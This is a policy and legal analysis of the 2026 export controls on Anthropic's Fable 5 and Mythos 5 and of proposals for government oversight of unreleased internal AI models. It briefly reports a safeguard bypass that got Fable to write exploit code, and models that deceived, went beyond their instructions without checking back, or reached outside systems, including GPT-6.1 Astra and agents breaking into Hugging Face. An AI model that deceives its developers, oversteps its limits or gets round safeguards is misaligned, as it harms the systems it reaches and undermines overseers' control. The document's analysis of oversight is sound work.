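Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said officials had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

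Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. Using their method, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the finding, but accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

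The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic later tested how much the Amazon method had unlocked. All eight other models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position. The tests covered only one bypass, so it is still reasonable to worry that a better one might have given any member of the public what only vetted partners were supposed to have.

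On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions would regain access. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

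A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter includes no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

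### What is on the record and what leaked

Anthropic's public statements establish the dates, the scope of the order and the withdrawal of the models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the first letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The fullest official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said they did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks.

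Commerce did not publish the first letter, so its wording, legal basis and threat of criminal and civil penalties are known from leaked copies. Reuters and Bloomberg each saw a copy, and their accounts largely agree, differing mainly on the reasons given. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both can be true if the letter stated the risk that the law requires but gave no facts to support it. Another report, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, rests on one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also treats the report with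 caution.

When members pressed Kessler during his testimony on who had evaluated the risks, he pointed to CAISI, the civilian testing unit in Commerce. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has made CAISI's view public, and the researchers may have formed it after 12 June. If they held it earlier, the evaluation behind the letter must have been based on something other than the overall strength of the safeguards.

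### How Commerce controls one company by letter

Most export controls apply to every company that sells a listed item, but Commerce can also write privately to a single company and tell it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that the letters do not need their formal approval.

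The legal basis is fairly clear from the leaked text. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence by individual notice where there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

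Neither provision fits the letter well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds so broadly. The statute requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process, whether officials had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

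### Whether using a model exports it

Even a perfectly drafted letter can only restrict exports, and much of the legal argument is about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the term to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the second, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's home country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats the company as having sent them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) are not foreign persons, so showing them the same designs is not an export.

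Under CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

A transfer of model weights fits these definitions fairly easily. Someone who copies the weights to a server in another country has sent the technology itself abroad, and letting a foreign employee in California work directly with them is probably a release. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

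Ordinary use of the models is much harder to fit within export control law. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access, but the bill was still pending when the controls ended. Its sponsors presumably thought Commerce did not already have that power.

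Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best counterargument, which is based on distillation. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Against this argument, the essay draws a close analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

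Rozenshtein also raises the theory that the outputs are the controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the output. But it would justify controls on particular answers, and the letter restricted whole models without identifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

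Other laws don't easily solve the problem. US sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

On the present text, Commerce has a strong claim to control the transfer of weights but a weak claim to control access through an interface. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to rule on the question and little left to block.

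### The same rule applied to internal models

The June letter named the models it covered, and nothing in the published quotations would extend the licence requirement to a new model, even if Anthropic had made it by training Mythos 5 for another two months and renaming it. Kessler's account suggests that Commerce could have written another letter within days, but only if it knew of a reason to. Commerce learned of Fable's weakness because Amazon could use Fable, whereas an internal model has no customers to find and report its flaws. Supporters of compulsory disclosure have since used the episode to make their case.

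Commerce could instead control models by what they can do. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under classification 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Such a control could apply to a model as soon as it met the description, whether or not the company planned to release it.

The legal objections to the June letter would be weaker for access inside a company than outside it. Researchers who build models handle weights, architectures and training code, which are much closer to what the regulation means by technology than a chatbot's answers are. The doubt about remote access would still apply to a colleague who only types questions into an internal version. But a company whose models write most of its code could hardly rely on the distinction between building a model and using one. A foreign engineer barred from the newest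 model would lose the tool colleagues depended on most. If Commerce also treated the model's outputs as controlled technology, that engineer might not be allowed to read much of the company's new code.

The government might in effect ask a company to divide its research teams by nationality, or to apply for a licence for each foreign researcher whenever a new model passed the threshold. The first letter demanded an "individually-validated license", which requires a separate application for specified transactions. At the pace of model development in 2026, if a licence took two months to arrive, the company could already have replaced the model it covered.

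Such a control would still leave out much of what worries people about recursive self-improvement. It would guard against foreign acquisition of a model but do little to prevent a loss of human control. A team made up only of US citizens could use an internal model to build a stronger one, and that model to build the next, without exporting anything, so it would not need a licence or have to tell the government. Licence applications for foreign colleagues would reveal that a model existed, but export law gives officials no general right to test it or to see how its developer uses it.

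### How many AI researchers are foreign nationals

The harm from barring foreign staff depends on how many there are, and AI companies do not routinely publish that number. Rozenshtein argues that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, but he does not estimate how many.

The best-known estimate comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, updated in 2024. The update covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those working at US institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China, 37% in the United States, and the rest in other countries.

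This is a poor measure of whom a deemed-export rule would affect. The country of a first degree does not establish nationality, and someone who studied in Beijing twenty years ago may now be a US citizen or hold a green card. The sample includes universities as well as companies. It also predates the rapid growth of the frontier developers, which now publish much less of their work and so may be underrepresented among conference authors. Taken literally, the figures mean that about 63% of these researchers began their careers abroad. The share who are legally foreign persons must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but losing even a fifth of a research staff would be serious.

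A narrower rule might cover only nationals of the countries named in section 744.22. British and Canadian researchers could then keep working as before. But China is one of those countries, and by MacroPolo's count it is the largest foreign source of AI researchers.

### What controls would protect

The case for acting early is that a licence requirement does nothing once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights. Hoefer sets out two tests for deciding when to control a model. Under an incremental test, the government asks whether the model gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control. Anthropic's defence in June, that other public models could do what Fable had done, relied on the incremental test. That defence would often fail for an internal model, which may well be ahead of everything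 on the market. On this point, the case for controlling internal models is stronger than it was for the models that Commerce controlled.

The case for export controls is in one respect weaker for an unreleased model than for a public one. Foreign states can exploit a public model by getting around its safeguards or by distilling it, and cutting off foreign users makes both harder. A model with no outside users isn't exposed to either, so the remaining risk is theft by hackers or insiders. A licence requirement would not stop hackers, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a crime. Licensing might still help by making officials vet foreign staff before they get access to the model's weights, but it would not address Americans recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

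R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods that inspectors can trace. This is a good argument about weights on a stolen disk, but it is less convincing about a model that runs on its owner's servers, because Anthropic could switch that model off worldwide by midnight. The obstacle in June was the lack of a reliable way to check users' nationality. Employers already know the nationality of their staff, so a company could enforce a nationality-based rule on its own researchers much more easily than on the public.

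### Allies, testers and the incentive to stay quiet

Axios reported that losing the models under the June controls had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. The 26 June list contained only American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners in Project Glasswing. Defenders abroad had lost a tool for finding flaws in their systems, some of which run the same software as American systems.

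A control on every internal model would also hinder outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. Its British staff are foreign persons, so they could need a licence to do the same for the next model. Private testing groups with foreign staff would face the same problem. Commerce could exempt approved testers, as it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time", so outside testers might hesitate to plan long projects.

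The effect on disclosure is harder to judge because the threat of controls could make companies either more or less willing to share information. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS can restrict their models if they ignore the process in Trump's June order, S&P Global reported. Fear of another letter may well lead companies to join the voluntary review. But Anthropic had shown Fable to the government before the launch, and this did not prevent the controls. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about internal models, because describing a model's abilities gives officials the facts they would need to justify a control.

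After the letter, Anthropic offered the government more access, promising designated agencies earlier use of models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, help from its engineers, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may serve companies better than litigation. That is sensible advice for a company whose main product the government has just shut down, but it is less helpful for predicting what a company would volunteer about a model that officials had never heard of. Anthropic's promise covers testing "before broad release", and a model kept for internal research may never be broadly released.

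Clearer rules would make it less risky for a company to speak up, because it could predict the consequences. According to MLex, when Kessler was asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide standards for evaluating frontier models, he answered, "I think that's going to happen". At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

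## The America First Policy Institute's plan to reach undisclosed models

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could restrict Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had already released it, but officials cannot write a letter restricting a model they don't know exists. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, published in July 2026, proposes three ways to address this problem. None is in force. The institute is outside the government, though it has close ties to the people who would have to carry out the proposals.

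Brooke Rollins and Larry Kudlow, who both worked in Trump's first White House, founded the institute in 2021 to promote an "America First" agenda. Rollins is now Trump's agriculture secretary, and Kudlow chairs the institute. It is a private non-profit and does not speak for the government. In April 2026 its AI specialist Yusuf Mahmood gave written testimony to the House select committee on China, partly about how Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.

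The institute praises both Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls, and presents its plan as a way to fix them. The president and the agencies would make the changes, not Congress. This is consistent with a September statement, listed on the institute's *AI and Emerging Technology* page, in which its AI chair, Michael Faulkender, favoured using existing legal powers to handle national security risks.

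### How far ahead the hidden models are

The institute's argument starts from the claim that only AI companies' own staff can use the world's best models. It defines "undisclosed models" as internal models that a company has just finished training and that nobody outside the company knows about. It estimates that these models were about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026.

Some lead must exist, since a company has a model before it can sell it, but the size of the lead is harder to establish. The institute states the figure without deriving it, and its main example, OpenAI's o3, is a poor fit because the model was already public knowledge before its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

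Comparing the dates of first access and release is the most direct check. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public got its first Mythos model, Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff got the early version of Mythos Preview.

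Estimates of capability give a similar answer. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed that at the start of April the best public models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a bit over an hour, and that the best internal models could complete tasks that take a bit under two hours. If those mean 70 and 110 minutes, the internal models could handle tasks 1.57 times as long, a difference of 0.65 doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a lead of about 2.3 months. The conversion is rough because METR's rate applies to tasks that models complete 50% of the time.

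Buck Shlegeris also arrived at 2.5 months, using a different method, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. He works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and he asked how far into the future an outsider would have to see to know as much as an insider. His figure estimates the value of useful information, much of it about safety methods and company behavior, so it cannot confirm a lead in capability. He doubted that insiders still learned of new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. OpenAI had finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept the breakthrough behind its o1 model quiet for ten months, but competition had since forced companies to release faster.

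Two months is therefore a reasonable average gap for early 2026, but individual cases range from a few weeks to most of a year. That average may also be out of date. Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink at first, then grow once a company's own models had put it so far ahead that it no longer needed to hurry. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people familiar with the two companies said in November that both had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. In one visible example, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

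### What officials can miss

The second premise is that existing policy takes effect only when a company plans a release. This is true of access under the order and of the June export controls, which covered two named models. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls, and imagines foreign staff who are barred from using Mythos 5 working freely with a stronger "Mythos 5.5". But the premise holds only for federal policy. California and New York require companies to address the risks of internal use, though federal agencies do not supervise compliance.

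From this the institute concludes that a company could develop dangerous capabilities without the government knowing. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up set up by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, so there is no release date to count back from. But the institute overstates the problem when it writes that undisclosed models are "entirely unknown" to the government, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown officials models before release. Officials know what companies choose to tell them but have no good way to find out what the companies left out.

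The institute worries about theft because a foreign service that stole an undisclosed model would have better tools for attack than American defenders had ever tried. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. It is still worth more to a thief. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders find the newest unreleased models especially hard to assess. The government would therefore struggle to estimate the damage after a theft.

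The institute's worry about employees is less well supported. It says foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies, and unvetted Chinese nationals perhaps as much as 50% of all researchers there. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the foreign researchers are Chinese, and MacroPolo's conference data gives little support for that. None of the institute's three options would vet employees or remove their access to a model, though officials would learn what a disloyal employee could do with it and might then demand better safeguards.

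### Three options

The mildest option would change only how officials interpret the order, which already lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the other offices that run the framework could announce that asking this involves giving the government access to the model. A participating company would give them access as soon as a model matched or beat the best one otherwise available inside the company on the classified cyber tests. This would apply at any stage of development, whether or not the company planned to release that version. Participation would remain voluntary.

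Under the second option, the president would require top companies to submit new models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies at the same early point, if the models were above the cyber threshold or probably would be once tested. The institute does not name a law that would allow this. Section 3 of the order could not be the basis for a licensing or preclearance scheme. A duty to share is not quite a licensing requirement, since a company could keep using its model without waiting for an answer, but its lawyers would certainly argue that it amounts to one. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is only a partial precedent, because he demanded information about unreleased models, not the models themselves.

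The third option is a regular report, monthly for example, on a company's best undisclosed models. It could include benchmark scores, the computing power the company devotes to running such models internally, and known weaknesses in the models and the infrastructure around them. The president could require the reports or invite companies to send them. Officials would not get to use the models. This is the only option in which the institute names CAISI as a recipient.

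| Option | Trigger | Recipients | What the government gets | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the order's framework | A model equals or beats the company's best on the classified cyber tests | "Appropriate" offices, such as the NSA, Treasury and CISA | Use of the model | No |
| Require access | The same point, for models above the cyber threshold or likely to be | NSA, Treasury and other agencies | Use of the model | Yes |
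| Periodic reports | The calendar, for example once a month | NSA, Treasury, CAISI and other offices | Information only | Could be either |

The Treasury is included because of an earlier part of the order. According to the text in the Federal Register, Trump told the Treasury secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A clearinghouse with early access to the strongest model could repair flaws before anyone else found them. The institute calls this defensive hardening, and it is why the institute prefers that the government have access to models rather than only know about them.

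The idea predates the order. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Delaney and Acharya in AI Frontiers, described the internal period before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders could prepare. It suggested that CAISI extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development. The institute keeps the buffer but gives the lead role to the NSA and the Treasury.

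### One model, day by day

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0. Its staff start using it on day 7, trusted partners get it on day 60, and the public gets it on day 90.

Under the order, the government can get access from day 30 at the earliest, and only if the company agrees. By then the company's staff have been using the model for 23 days. Without the order, only the company would have the model for the 53 days from day 7 to day 60. The order can open the last 30 of those days to officials. The rejected May draft set the window at 90 days, so it would have opened 30 days before training ended. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some people in the industry had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Officials would then have waited until day 46.

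The institute's trigger is a test score rather than a release date. If running the classified tests takes three days, officials get the model on day 3, before most of the company's staff. They could get an unfinished version even earlier if a mid-training checkpoint had already beaten the company's previous best score. With monthly reports, they would learn of the model within the first month but could use it only if the company also took part in the voluntary review.

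| Rule | First day officials could use the model | Days of staff use before that |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day window | 46 | 39 |
| 30-day window (in force, voluntary) | 30 | 23 |
| 90-day window (rejected draft) | 0 or earlier | 0 |
| The institute's trigger | 3 or earlier | 0 |
| Monthly reports alone | Never | Not applicable |

For this model, the institute's plan would gain the government about 27 days, giving defenders 87 days instead of 60 to look for flaws before the public launch. Real cases vary widely. If the order had existed in early 2026, the window for Mythos Preview would have opened on 8 March, only twelve days after Anthropic's staff first had the model. Officials would have waited about five months for GPT-4, which OpenAI kept internal for six.

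Whether the early weeks matter depends on what officials want to find out. A test on day 3 can show what a model can do when asked, but it is less likely to show what the model does unasked during a long job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures. Government testers with the model on day 3 might well have missed them too. To learn of them, the testers would have needed to hear from the company again after its staff had put the model to work.

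### Models that never come out

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a model can also stay internal permanently. If the company in the example cancels both releases on day 50, the order no longer has a release date to count from. Officials who began a review on day 30 have no stated right to continue it, and officials who had planned to start on day 55 get no access. Under the institute's trigger, officials still get the model on day 3. The monthly reports would continue as long as the model remained the company's best, and the figures on computing power would help show whether staff were still using it.

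OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September, confirming on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, and the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

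A company still has the model after cancelling its launch, and a model that works well alone is attractive for research. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, which suggests limits on internal use but is not a promise to stop it. GPT-6.1 Astra was never a secret in the institute's sense, since officials could read about it in The Wall Street Journal, but the order gave them no right to examine it. Its reported faults would matter inside a company too.

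More such decisions may follow. Citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills does not establish how many employees hold each view, but neither company's reply contradicts the report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

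Companies also have commercial reasons to hold models back. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would keep their strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it. Mills describes a similar idea, in which companies keep the frontier model to themselves and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. The order does not define "release", so it is unclear whether selling such a product to a partner would count.

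The institute's case is strongest for models that companies don't plan to release, but its voluntary option is also weakest for them. A company that wants to launch a product has reason to cooperate with reviewers, because the government can make the launch difficult. A company that has decided against a launch loses much less by refusing. Only mandatory access or reporting would reliably cover a model that its owner intends to keep internal.

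### Too many versions, the wrong tests and more copies

The institute's wording would cover many of the checkpoints that a company saves during training, so the NSA would spend much of its time on near-duplicates. Suppose a company runs the classified tests once a week during twelve weeks of training, and the seventh checkpoint is the first to match its previous best model. If the scores keep rising, the last six checkpoints all meet the trigger before anyone has started preparing the model for use. Later variants that only tie the record would also meet it, since the institute includes models "at" the company's best level.

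The institute chose a strict trigger because it feared that companies would alter a model slightly, or claim that they did not intend to release that version. A minimum margin would deal with most of the duplicates without reopening that loophole. A company could be required to give access only when a model beat the last version officials had seen by, say, a tenth. If the comparison were with the last version the company had trained, the company could improve its models in small steps and never have to give access. Delaney and colleagues recommend a comparable rule for companies' own risk reports, with a new report whenever a "substantially more capable or riskier" model goes into internal use.

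The start of internal use would also make a workable trigger, because a company can date it. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. A duty tied to that decision would bring officials in on day 7 of the example, and they would not have to deal with the checkpoints. The duty would miss earlier accidents, such as one reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), in which an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing.

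If a trigger is based on secret tests, the company cannot run them and would have to guess from its own results when a model had become its best on the government's measure. The NSA could instead place a sealed version of the tests on the company's servers, though the questions might leak.

If disclosure depended on cyber scores, all three options, like the order, could miss models that are better at AI research than at hacking. The institute would add tests for dangers such as biological weapons once those capabilities were advanced enough, but it proposes none for research ability. This is a strange omission, since the institute argues that internal models matter partly because they speed up AI research. Good research tests are hard to build, so it may be more practical to expand the reports. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report how much their models contribute to research,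 alongside test scores. The government could ask for that without designing another classified benchmark.

Finally, government access could make the models easier to steal. The institute wants agencies to use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which is a bigger undertaking than testing the models. To run a model on a classified network, the NSA would need a copy of the weights there. OpenAI protects Astra with strict isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the model does, and a government copy would need protection at least as good. Agencies could do most of their work on the company's servers without a copy, but the company might then see which flaws the government was looking for. The NSA would not accept that for its most sensitive systems.

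Reports carry a smaller version of the same risk. A monthly list of the weaknesses in every leading AI company's models and infrastructure would be worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to put their information on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use a public version as a guide. Agencies could apply the same caution when sharing reports with each other, since an office that needs to know a model's capabilities may not need details of the company's security weaknesses.

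## Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU, and proposed federal disclosure rules

The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies send federal agencies regular reports on their best internal models. Two states have already passed laws that partly do this. California has required large developers to report on the risks of internal use since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. EU law may also cover internal models, though lawyers disagree about how far. None of these laws expressly requires a company to report how much AI speeds up its own research, but several federal proposals from 2026 would.

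### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its duties on internal use apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Revenue is an odd test for internal models, because a company that releases nothing earns little. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has never released a model, is probably exempt for that reason.

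A covered company must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" its models, a phrase *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes from the statute. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

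Under California's law, the company picks the tests, writes the assessment and sends the state only a summary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the state gets none of the underlying evaluation data and cannot independently verify what it receives. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Faster research does not meet this definition, so a company whose models did half of its research could truthfully report that it had found no catastrophic risk.

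The quarterly summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and within the emergency office only staff who need to know may read them. The office may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but this permission does not explicitly cover the summaries, so federal officials might not see them.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most of the definition's criteria require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the incident met that test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests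 that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

Employees may be a better check than the emergency office because they know which models the company is using. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report critical risks to the state attorney general, and it lets those employees ask a court for an injunction. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

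### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require the same kind of published framework and quarterly summaries on internal use. The summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, which has much more experience with companies' confidential records than a disaster agency.

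New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers must also register, so New York will know which companies the law covers. California has no register. Kwon and Casper note that registration identifies developers but not their internal systems, and that the New York act has no whistleblower protections. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

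Neither state defines "extensively". Suppose a company gives a new model to 20 of its 2,000 researchers, and those 20 use it to run thousands of agents around the clock. Measured by computing power, it could be the most heavily used model in the company, even though only 1% of the researchers use it. The company can choose whichever interpretation suits it until a regulator or court objects.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

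The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, the usable product built around a model. Article 2(1)(a) applies to companies that put a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use" in the Union. Deploying an internal research assistant could fit that definition. For general-purpose models, however, the article mentions only placing them on the market.

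One of the recitals, the non-binding explanations at the start of the Act, partly closes this gap. It provides that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model should count as being on the market. It then excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, its next sentence adds that models with systemic risk, which include nearly all frontier models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the recital can be cited both for and against covering frontier models used only internally.

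Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. A model that designs training experiments and also fixes bugs in a commercial product has more than one purpose. But a company could keep a separate copy for research alone and argue that the copy is exempt. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A company might therefore describe months of internal deployment as testing, though this becomes less convincing once hundreds of staff depend on the model for their daily work.

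Whether the Act covers an internal system may also depend on where staff use it. A company's staff in Dublin or Paris who use the system are using it in the Union. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the argument for coverage has to rely on Article 2(1)(c), which applies when a system's output is used in the Union. Code that the system wrote might end up in a product sold in Europe, but it seems too broad a reading to say that every such product brings the internal model under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* concludes that the question remains open. The case for coverage seems good where European staff use the system and weak where a model serves only American researchers.

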